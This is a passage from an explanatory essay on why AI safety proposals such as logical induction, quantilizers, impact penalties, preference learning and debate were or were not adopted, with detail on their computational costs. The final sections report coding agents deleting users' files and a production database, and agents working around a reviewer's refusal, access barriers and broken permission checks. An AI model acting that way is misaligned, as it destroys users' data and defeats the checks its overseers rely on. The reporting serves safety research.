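Profits can also take a very long time to arrive. Suppose a trader in the slow program example holds only one share at a time and buys the first on day 5. It collects its profit on day 32. If it then buys another, it has to wait until day 2³², about 4 billion, and the next wait ends on a day whose number has more than a billion digits. By then the trader has made three profits of about $0.10 each. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose such traders to keep the proofs simple and that a cleverer one would profit sooner, but they don't calculate how much sooner.

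The criterion doesn't require good prices on any particular day. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make only a limited profit from those prices.

Many statistical methods also have guarantees that hold only in the limit, and scientists use them on finite data. Mercier and colleagues reply that scientists can rely on those methods because they know roughly how fast the errors shrink, which they don't know for logical induction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) credits logical inductors with many desirable properties but likewise objects that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

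### The market needs more time than its traders

A better search method could make the algorithm faster, but not efficient by the criterion's standard for traders. If a program could calculate the prices for day n in time polynomial in n, an efficient trader could run the same program and know the prices before placing its order.

The trader can exploit the earlier sentence, which states that its own price is below $0.50. If the trader calculates a price below $0.50, the sentence is true, so it buys one share. Otherwise the sentence is false, so it sells one. It gains at least $0.50 either way. The rule about smooth responses doesn't prevent this, because the trader calculates the price first and then orders a fixed number of shares. By waiting for each bet to pay off before making the next, the trader can make unlimited profit with limited risk, so the prices fail the criterion.

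So no logical inductor can calculate its prices in polynomial time. Logical induction has reached the second of the five stages, computability, and can't reach the third unless its definition changes.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in a simpler setting. For every program that predicts whether the next order will be a buy or a sell, another program can place orders that make every prediction wrong. The paper also shows that for every computable trader, there is a computable market that defeats it, but another trader may profit from the same prices. This is why a logical inductor has to deal with all its traders at once.

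### Can the usual shortcuts help?

The new update for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning reduced computation by ignoring human replies that could never be best. A logical inductor would need a similar way to ignore useless traders. But a trader that has done nothing for a million days may start trading when a pattern appears that only it can detect. No general method can distinguish such a trader from one that will never trade, so the algorithm keeps them all.

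Approximation is more promising for the price search, where a computer could start with rough prices and improve them step by step instead of trying every list. But small errors add up. If the combined trader can gain one cent every day, its profit has no limit and the guarantee is lost. The errors must shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite, though they don't have to halve each day. Errors of 1/n² dollars on day n would work, since they total about $1.64, but errors of 1/n dollars would not. Checking only a sample of the possible true and false labels could also miss the combination in which a trader wins.

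The remaining option is to weaken the requirement so that the market competes with fewer traders. The definition is easy to change in this way because it doesn't depend on polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the traders would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. With linear-time traders, for example, the argument about predictable prices implies only that the market must take somewhat more than linear time.

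Limiting the traders' computation could weaken a logical inductor, because each of its properties depends on some trader to enforce it. The trader that sells a claim and its negation needs very little computation, so almost any limit would allow it. A linear limit would exclude a trader that needs n² steps to detect a pattern, and market prices might then never reflect that pattern. Restricting the traders also doesn't remove the exponential computation needed for budgeting or for searching for prices.

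Garrabrant and colleagues therefore suggest combining these changes. A developer would choose a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, then use gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. In 2016 they called the performance of this approach an open empirical question. Later proposals for language models and bounded inductive agents also rely on limited sets of traders.

Even a fast logical inductor would lack a way to focus on a chosen question, which a practical reasoner needs. For example, a user couldn't direct it to work on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because the algorithm sets prices for whatever sentences its traders mention. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program could decide how to spend the computing time and use a logical inductor to find out which facts are related, but they call this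 speculative.

### Is a proof of possibility enough?

Garrabrant and colleagues did not design logical induction for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, not to the efficient methods that engineers use. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simple ones and to those that predict well. It is uncomputable, but many practical methods also combine several predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones.

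"Logical Induction" succeeds as a proof of possibility. A well-known 2013 proposal for assigning probabilities to logical sentences turned out to have no computable approximation. An earlier algorithm by Abram Demski was computable and became consistent in the limit, but it wasn't guaranteed to learn patterns before the proofs arrived. "Logical Induction" showed that a program could do this while also holding accurate beliefs about itself, which one could reasonably doubt before 2016.

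Logical induction also gave researchers a clearer concept to work with. Levine still presents it in 2026 as one answer to the problem of uncertainty about mathematics, and applies it to programs that, like FairBot, read their opponent's source code. Such a program could use a logical inductor to estimate the probability that its opponent will cooperate, and revise that estimate while it is still searching for a proof. This use needs only the definition and the theorems, not a fast program.

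A more ambitious defense is that an ideal helps engineers build reliable approximations. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) expect practical systems to use shortcuts, but argue that these will be easier to make robust if scientists can relate them to an algorithm known to behave well. The 2016 paper gives the example of a neural network training method that approximates Bayesian inference.

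Researchers can calculate exact Bayesian probabilities for small problems and measure how far off an approximation is. Logical induction doesn't provide a similar standard. Any finite record of prices could be the beginning of a logical inductor, so no finite test can show that a system meets or fails the logical induction criterion. A developer can test whether a system's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1, but that test comes from ordinary probability theory.

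The analogy with Solomonoff is also weaker than it may seem, because practical methods can resemble his theory without being derived from it. Any practical use of logical induction is more likely to come from letting simple traders correct a shared set of probabilities than from the guarantee about all efficient traders.

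## What has been built from the ideas behind logical induction?

Later researchers kept parts of logical induction without requiring a system to withstand every efficient trader. Boundedly rational inductive agents choose actions by auction among competing programs. Other researchers test or train language models by looking for bets that would guarantee a profit against the models' answers. Like logical induction, heuristic estimators assign numbers to unproved mathematical claims, but they use the structure of the problem instead of traders.

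### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces a long series of choices. Each choice earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent also states how much it expects to earn. It gets advice from hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

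- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it earns.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and in those tests the hypothesis falls further and further short of its promises.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises a reward of 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so tests will never discredit this hypothesis. The agent must therefore raise its own estimate to at least 0.49. Since it can't overestimate forever, it must also earn that much, which requires taking the bet. It learns to do so without calculating the digits in advance.

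An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one that has lost everything eventually gets another chance.

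For example, a hypothesis that recommends the option with a certain reward of 0.4 but promises 0.9 loses 0.5 each time it pays 0.9 to win. It soon can't afford to outbid the hypothesis that promises 0.49, which pays 0.49 and gets back 0.5 on average.

The auction takes far less computation than a logical inductor's search for prices, because the agent only has to run a limited number of hypotheses and find the highest bid. The reward settles each round, so the agent never has to check combinations of true and false sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes about t² steps in round t, the agent can run in about t² × log t steps, which is still polynomial.

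The agent must be slower than its hypotheses, for much the same reason that a logical inductor must be slower than its traders. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1 every time. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would violate the second condition.

As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the limit. One allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives the hypothesis in position i on the list nothing up to round i, and then 1/(n × i²) in each later round n. If the other hypotheses keep bidding 0.5, the second hypothesis can outbid them after about 20 rounds, but the tenth needs about 5 × 10²² rounds and the hundredth needs more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. A designer could share the allowance more evenly among a short list of hypotheses, but the guarantees would then cover only that list.

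The theory also handles choices that refer to the agent itself. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's own program would choose A, and 0 otherwise. An agent that could deduce everything about itself would run into a contradiction, because knowing that it will choose one option makes the other look better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A almost every time, since B gives no reward whenever the agent chooses it.

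This theory comes directly from logical induction. Demski is a MIRI researcher, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that work by Garrabrant and colleagues partly inspired the theory. They reject the more obvious approach of taking probabilities from a logical inductor and choosing the action with the highest expected reward, because the inductor can't reliably predict the results of actions the agent doesn't take.

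The agent lacks some of logical induction's benefits. It estimates only its own rewards, and whether a stronger version could also have consistent beliefs is an open question. It considers only the current round, so it doesn't plan ahead. The paper has no experiments, and it leaves open whether the theory can help build better systems.

### Betting against language models

The work on language models uses a much older idea. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a finite set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can combine bets at those odds into a guaranteed profit. Such a combination is called a Dutch book. The trader in the previous section used one by selling a claim and its negation for $0.60 each. Finding a Dutch book doesn't require knowing which claims are true, so researchers can test whether forecasts about events years away are consistent.

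Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wrote ten such checks for *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. A forecaster failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50 percent to a claim and 60 percent to its negation.

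OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58 percent of the questions from forecasting websites and 52 percent of those based on news articles. It failed about as often when the researchers asked the same question in different words.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but the strength and even the direction of this relationship depended on the check. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Inconsistency on the conditional check correlated with this error at 0.92 for the website questions and 0.71 for the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The study covered few forecasters, and part of the relationship probably arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

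Paleka and colleagues then tried to correct the inconsistencies. Their program asked a model several related questions, adjusted the answers until no set of bets against them would guarantee a profit, and returned the adjusted forecast. This made the model more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. A forecaster with no knowledge can still pass several of the ten checks by answering 50 percent to every question.

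In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the consistency of a whole set of answers at once. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. They asked the model about all 14 events that can be made by combining these ranges, using separate sessions. They used linear programming, an efficient method, to find the most profitable set of bets.

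In one case, the model gave 40.00 percent to the first of two neighboring ranges, 38.33 percent to the second and 81.67 percent to the return falling in either. The separate probabilities add up to only 78.33 percent, so a trader who buys a $1 bet on each range and sells a $1 bet on the combination makes 3.34 cents whatever happens, or 0.011 per unit of stake. This figure also measures the inconsistency, because the model would have to change at least one answer by 1.1 percentage points to make all three consistent.

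Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit of stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but they ranked in a similar order on both measures.

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely because it was unusually consistent, but irrelevant remarks in the question could make it about ten times less consistent. Remarks about the user's phone battery being at 70 percent and about having had coffee each had a significant effect. Averaging several answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were the same on all five attempts. The inconsistency almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one session, but most people don't ask the questions that way.

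These tests resemble logical induction but weren't derived from it. Neither paper cites it, and both use the theory of Dutch books, which logical induction also adapts. The tests are much weaker because they only check a fixed set of answers at one moment. A logical inductor must also avoid being exploited by traders who spot a pattern and wait for the proofs that will make their bets pay.

### Training against small traders

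*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses guaranteed profit as a training penalty. It limits how many related claims each trader can bet on, whereas logical induction limits the time traders have to compute their bets.

Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to each of three claims about a yes-or-no ballot: Ann and Bob voted differently, Bob and Carl voted differently, and Ann and Carl voted differently. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. A trader who can bet on only two of them can't make a sure profit, but one who can bet on all three can sell a contract on each that pays $1 if the claim is true, collecting $3 and paying out at most $2.

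The limit makes checking tractable, because for any fixed group size the work is polynomial in the number of claims. A hundred claims contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each triple has at most eight combinations of true and false. Checking all the claims together is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method. For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 1 to each of 500 requirements for a school timetable. Those probabilities are consistent only if some timetable meets every requirement, so the checker would have to determine whether such a timetable exists.

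Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training can produce inconsistency. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who says a claim is true, and half from one who says it is false. The first author writes formally 80 percent of the time, and the second does so 20 percent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80 percent when asked formally and 20 percent when asked casually. A trader can buy at $0.20, sell at $0.80 and keep $0.60, or 0.30 per unit of stake. More data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

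Dragonevskiy looked for such profits in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first column of figures gives the main measure, chosen in advance. The second compares a yes-or-no question in Russian with a true-or-false question in English about the same claim.

| Model | Median profit, main measure | Mean profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 |
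| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 |

The main measure was below 0.05 for every model, and Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if it was that low. The larger profits between formats came from a later analysis of the same data, so they are weaker evidence. With the largest model, the profits came mostly from comparisons of mountains and rivers, and hardly at all from questions about capital cities.

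The zeros for the larger Qwen models are also less impressive than they look. The 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, and a model that does this can be consistent while often being wrong.

The training experiments began with the smallest model. The program calculated how much the best trader could earn from a claim and its negation, or from one claim in two formats, and subtracted that profit from the model's score. This almost eliminated the profit from negations, but two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found models avoiding losses both by answering 50 percent to everything and by giving confident answers that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

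A second experiment added a penalty for wrong answers to questions with known answers. The table compares the original model with ten runs trained only on facts and ten trained on facts with both penalties.

| Measure | Original model | Facts only | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
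| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs with both penalties met the standard for stability, and another just missed it. The bets were essential for reducing the profit between formats, which stayed at 0.137 with the accuracy penalty alone. The profit from negations fell to 0.118 with that penalty alone.

The method is harder to use on larger models. With the same settings, one of four runs with the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed. Lowering the weight on the traders' profit or raising the weight on accuracy avoided this, but Dragonevskiy tried each change in only two runs.

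All the training claims also came from templates, which gave the program the relations between them. In ordinary text, the trader would have to find related claims itself. Dragonevskiy began to address this by training a small network to choose among real bets and decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75 percent of its budget on the real bets, up from about half. But even a perfect trader wouldn't correct a model whose false beliefs are all consistent with each other.

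This scheme borrows from logical induction but isn't a version of it. Dragonevskiy credits Garrabrant and colleagues with the idea of judging beliefs by whether limited traders can exploit them, but the mathematics comes mostly from de Finetti and later work on probability and logic. The traders don't act over time, so the training doesn't reward a model for recognizing a mathematical pattern before anyone proves it.

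### Estimating from structure

A logical inductor learns to give more weight to traders that have done well. A heuristic estimator, which has no such track record to use, takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, and estimates the expression's value from those arguments.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any digits are calculated, the estimate is 90, an average of 4.5 for each digit. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty bring it to the exact sum, 78. The estimator treats the parts of a problem as independent until an argument shows how they are related.

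Like a proof checker, a heuristic estimator must be given its arguments. A general heuristic estimator is still hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues want it to be unable to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an argument would raise its estimate, it should already have raised the estimate. This requirement resembles a logical inductor's trust in its own future beliefs.

They also found an obstacle to computing such estimates. For one problem about normally distributed variables, it is #P-hard to find an estimator of a standard linear form whose errors are unrelated to a few simple quantities. This means that finding one is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

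Heuristic estimators address a similar subject to logical induction but use a different method. Christiano and colleagues trace them to a 2022 paper on the presumption of independence by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, and compare the estimators to proof checkers and to ordinary conditional expectations.

### Neural networks without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind most of this work, wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. The usual method is to try many random inputs, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that this is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on beating random sampling by analyzing a network's weights.

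A single artificial neuron shows why this might work. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron replaces negative numbers with 0. A formula gives its average output directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Random sampling would need about 340,000 inputs to reach a typical error of 0.001.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each neuron receives signals from every neuron in the previous layer. After the first layer, the signals no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the algorithm tracks their averages, how they vary together, and a series of corrections for departures from the bell curve. It updates these numbers layer by layer until it reaches the output,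 without running any inputs through the network.

The method works best in wide networks with random weights, where each neuron adds up many weakly related signals and the corrections are small. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers neurons that compute polynomials, while the main experiments used neurons that replace negative numbers with 0.

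In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC hasn't optimized the code.

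The advantage was especially large for rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, random sampling has only about a 1 percent chance of producing even one instance of an event that happens about twice in a million cases. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of such rare events with a typical error of less than 30 percent.

Deep networks are still difficult. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started a public contest to find better algorithms and predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best ones would avoid sampling entirely. The contest's first phase used networks with 32 layers. One entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), ran the same carefully spaced set of inputs through every network, without analyzing the weights. Its mean squared error was about 2.7 times lower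 than the reference result for random sampling.

The second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. These should suit ARC's approach better, because Wu and colleagues expect its error to depend on the ratio of depth to width, which fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64.

Trained networks are much harder to handle than random ones, and they are the ones that matter for safety. Training can make corrections important that would be negligible in a random network. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the algorithm advice about which corrections to track, and updating that advice at each step of training. Nobody has yet made this work. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random sampling on a 432-parameter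 model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks.

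## Did a workable algorithm lead to adoption?

If intractability kept people from using these proposals, use by people other than the original authors should have increased after a more tractable algorithm appeared, and the new users should have built on that algorithm.

How later researchers used a proposal, and when, is better evidence of adoption than how often they cited it. A researcher may cite quantilizers only to explain why strong optimization is dangerous, then solve the problem with a different method. In that case the proposal served only as motivation. Using it as a method would mean running its algorithm, extending its theorems or training a system with it. Citation counts can also understate a paper's influence. The Longterm Wiki's page on *Logical Inductors* (2016) rates the paper's importance at 85 out of 100 but lists only 39 citations, one of them marked as influential.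 Yet Oesterheld and colleagues and Dragonevskiy both took central ideas from logical induction.

### What later researchers used

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the easiest case to test because its more efficient algorithm has a clear publication date. Malik and colleagues presented the modified Bellman update in July 2018, two years after Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game. Three of the four people who defined the game also worked on the update, so the 2018 paper doesn't count as adoption.

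Researchers did a good deal of new work on assistance games in 2025 and 2026, but the main systems don't rely on the update. AssistanceZero fixes the human's policy, so it gives up the joint solution that the update was designed to find, and REVOIR uses a language model to guess what the user wants. The later work also isn't fully independent of the earlier work, because Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan worked on the original game, the update and AssistanceZero.

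The neglect of quantilizers is harder to explain by computing demands, because they needed little computation for single choices from the start. Carey, who tested quantilizers in 2019, considered them one of the AI safety field's best innovations but wrote that the field had paid them little attention. He suspected that researchers weren't sure what problem quantilizers solved that other algorithms didn't.

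Quantilizers need little compute to choose a chatbot's reply to a single prompt, and developers have had strong reasons to improve such replies since at least 2022, but they used best-of-n sampling instead. The compute that quantilizers need for long tasks therefore doesn't fully explain why they weren't adopted. The later papers that mention quantilizers mostly cite them as related work.

Impact penalties became easier to compute in several steps between 2018 and 2020, and Turner and colleagues describe the overhead of their SafeLife method as modest. But a few people did much of this work. Turner was first author of both the gridworld paper and the SafeLife paper, and Krakovna and Orseau worked on both relative reachability and the future-task method. The SafeLife benchmark is a clearer example of reuse, since Turner's group took it from Wainwright and Eckersley.

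Other researchers returned to these penalties in 2025 and 2026. Overman and Bayati kept the form of the penalty from attainable utility preservation but replaced its Q-values. The Q-values were the method's main computational advance, since they let it use less computation than relative reachability.

Logical induction had no such advance. MIRI's September 2016 announcement described the algorithm as computable but inefficient, and no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. Nobody uses the full algorithm, as we would expect if heavy computation prevents adoption, but researchers have used the definition of a logical inductor to design agents, study programs that read each other's code and plan training methods.

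| Proposal | First stated | Cheaper algorithm | What later researchers mainly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | 2016 | 2018 | The game itself, with a simulated human |
| Quantilizers | 2015 | Cheap from the start for single choices | Best-of-n, developed separately |
| Impact penalties | 2017 | 2018 to 2020 | The baseline and the form of the penalty |
| Logical induction | 2016 | None | The idea of limited traders |

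None of the four proposals fits both predictions well. Quantilizers didn't spread despite having an algorithm that needs little compute, and logical induction influenced research without such an algorithm. But all four had limited use, so it helps to compare them with a method that became standard.

### Learning from human preferences

The best-known success is the method that became reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them access to the reward function. People watched pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior and chose the better clip in each. The agent learned from a reward model trained on these choices.

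The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) reduced the time people had to spend giving feedback, but not the computation required. People gave feedback on only about 0.1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. If an agent took a million actions and a person needed three seconds to judge each one, judging them all would take 833 hours, while judging 0.1 percent would take 50 minutes. The paper presents this reduction as what made human oversight practical for the most advanced reinforcement learning systems of the time.

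The method also separated learning the goal from learning how to achieve it, so engineers could combine the reward model with a reinforcement learning algorithm they already used and replace that algorithm when a better one appeared.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* applied deep reinforcement learning to earlier ideas and helped introduce the method to more researchers, according to 2023 slides of the same title from a robot learning course at the University of Texas at Austin. The slides describe the paper's algorithmic contribution as not significant. If this is right, the important step was showing that an old idea worked on systems people already wanted to improve.

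Use then increased, as the cost explanation predicts. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries in 2020, and InstructGPT followed in 2022. All three kept the 2017 approach of training a reward model on human comparisons.

The method also made the product better. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This gave companies a strong commercial reason to adopt the method, whatever they thought about safety.

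Human comparisons are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Human comparisons are now one part of a larger process that also trains the model towards the values in a written constitution.

The inventors of preference learning helped to spread it. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also worked on InstructGPT. Their employer owned large language models and wanted to sell access to them. Most of the people who developed quantilizers and logical induction worked at MIRI, a nonprofit with no such product. Preference learning may have spread because its inventors worked at a company that could use it in a product.

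### Debate

*AI safety via debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei published in May 2018, offers a partial check. Christiano and Amodei had both worked on the preferences paper a year earlier, and all three were at OpenAI. Debate nevertheless did not become a standard training method.

Debate is meant for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this zero-sum game against each other.

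*AI safety via debate* supports the idea with an analogy to complexity theory. If a single system gives an answer and evidence for it, a judge with limited time can handle questions in NP, the class whose answers are easy to check. If two systems debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

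A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in 40 moves, with 30 options at each move. The full tree has about 10⁵⁹ lines of play. In a debate, one system plays White and the other Black, and the judge only has to look at the final position. If White can force a win, a perfect White player will reach one whatever Black does.

The judge saves time because the debaters do the work, and to play perfectly they may have to search the whole tree of possible arguments. The theorem therefore applies to extremely powerful debaters, not to any that an engineer could train. An honest system with limited computing power might lose to a dishonest one because it couldn't find the right reply.

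In 2023, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras reduced the computation the honest side needs with a version called doubly-efficient debate. It applies to questions that a person could settle by following a long procedure made of small steps. The honest system carries out the procedure, and its opponent tries to point to a mistake. If the procedure has a million steps, the honest system has to do them all, but the judge may only have to check the one in dispute. Having exponentially more computing power doesn't help the opponent. This version covers a narrower range of questions, because each needs a procedure short enough for the honest system to carry out.

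The use that followed was mostly in research. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined in 2025 how a developer might argue that an AI agent won't sabotage the company's own AI research. The agent would learn honesty through debate, and training would continue after deployment to keep it honest. The argument has four parts:

- The agent has become good at debate.
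- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest once it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues list research problems that must be solved before this argument would be convincing. Irving, the inventor, is also an author, so this is partly a continuation of his own work.

Researchers other than the inventors also took an interest. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described debate between AI systems, moderated by a person, as his group's main agenda. He traced it to the 2018 paper and to related work by Irving, Amanda Askell, Beth Barnes and Evan Hubinger.

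Being at OpenAI therefore doesn't explain why preference learning spread so much further than debate. The 2017 method worked on existing systems, while debate needed debaters that didn't exist yet, which supports the cost explanation. But people in 2018 also had little need for debate, because they could still judge most language model output without help.

### How developers handle destructive actions

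The need for impact penalties is now obvious. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, collected reports from July about GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that can work as a coding agent. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, reported that it had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for.

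In every incident that Vaughan describes, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can change. The incidents show that the broken-vase problem now affects paying customers, but they can't show how often such accidents happen, because the collection leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

By February 2026, OpenAI was already training its models to avoid one kind of destructive action. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that delete data. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during a task. During reinforcement learning, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not undoing them.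 It also added instructions for the model to ask the user about such conflicts before continuing.

Like the penalty for forbidden commands that Li and Shi tested, this reward targets a known failure. The simulated user's edits are known, so the training program can check directly whether the model kept them. But a model trained to preserve a user's edits will not necessarily leave a database alone.

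The sandbox provides more general protection. By default, a Codex agent on a user's computer can edit files only in the current workspace and can't use the network. In the cloud, it works in an isolated container. Its protection doesn't depend on the agent's goals or what the agent has learned, which is an advantage over any training penalty. But the sandbox can't protect files inside the workspace, and users can turn it off.

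Users sometimes have good reasons to loosen a sandbox's restrictions. OpenAI first released the cloud version of its agent with no network access. Users wanted to decide how much access to allow, partly because an agent may need to download software for its task. Designers of impact penalties face the same trade-off between safety and usefulness when they choose the penalty's weight. With a sandbox, the user can loosen the restriction for one project or one command.

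By September, OpenAI was also using broader training and written rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop for the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and other traps. Every task could be completed safely. The table gives the share of cases with each bad outcome.

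| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Written instructions alone cut Sol's overall rate by more than half. Astra, the newer model, did even better without the instructions, but it differs from Sol in many ways, so training it to be careful may not explain the whole improvement.

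The zeros for destructive actions call for some caution, because Sol also scored zero with the policy, and users accused that same model of deleting their files. Those users were mostly doing a different kind of work with fewer restrictions, so the test may have little bearing on their situation. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

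Another layer, called Auto-review, has a second model check commands that would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI tested what agents did after this reviewer refused a request. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying with a similar command, and Astra never did. Agents more often looked for ways around barriers in the software itself, such as a message denying access. Sol did so in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent, though the stakes in this test were mostly low.

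Anthropic has reported similar problems. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In September, it reported catching Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and the model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task.

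Several of these practices resemble the older proposals. OpenAI's simulated user is similar to the simulated human in an assistance game, and the confirmation policy determines when an agent should ask instead of acting. These resemblances are weak evidence of influence, because sandboxes come from computer security and ordinary software has asked users to confirm deletions for decades.

### Other explanations

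The amount of computation required was only one obstacle. Even with a tractable algorithm, a quantilizer still needs a trusted base distribution, and an assistance game still needs a model of the human. Carey listed several conditions a task must meet for quantilizing to make sense. For example, people must express everything important in either the score or the demonstrations, and a result only moderately better than a human's must be good enough.

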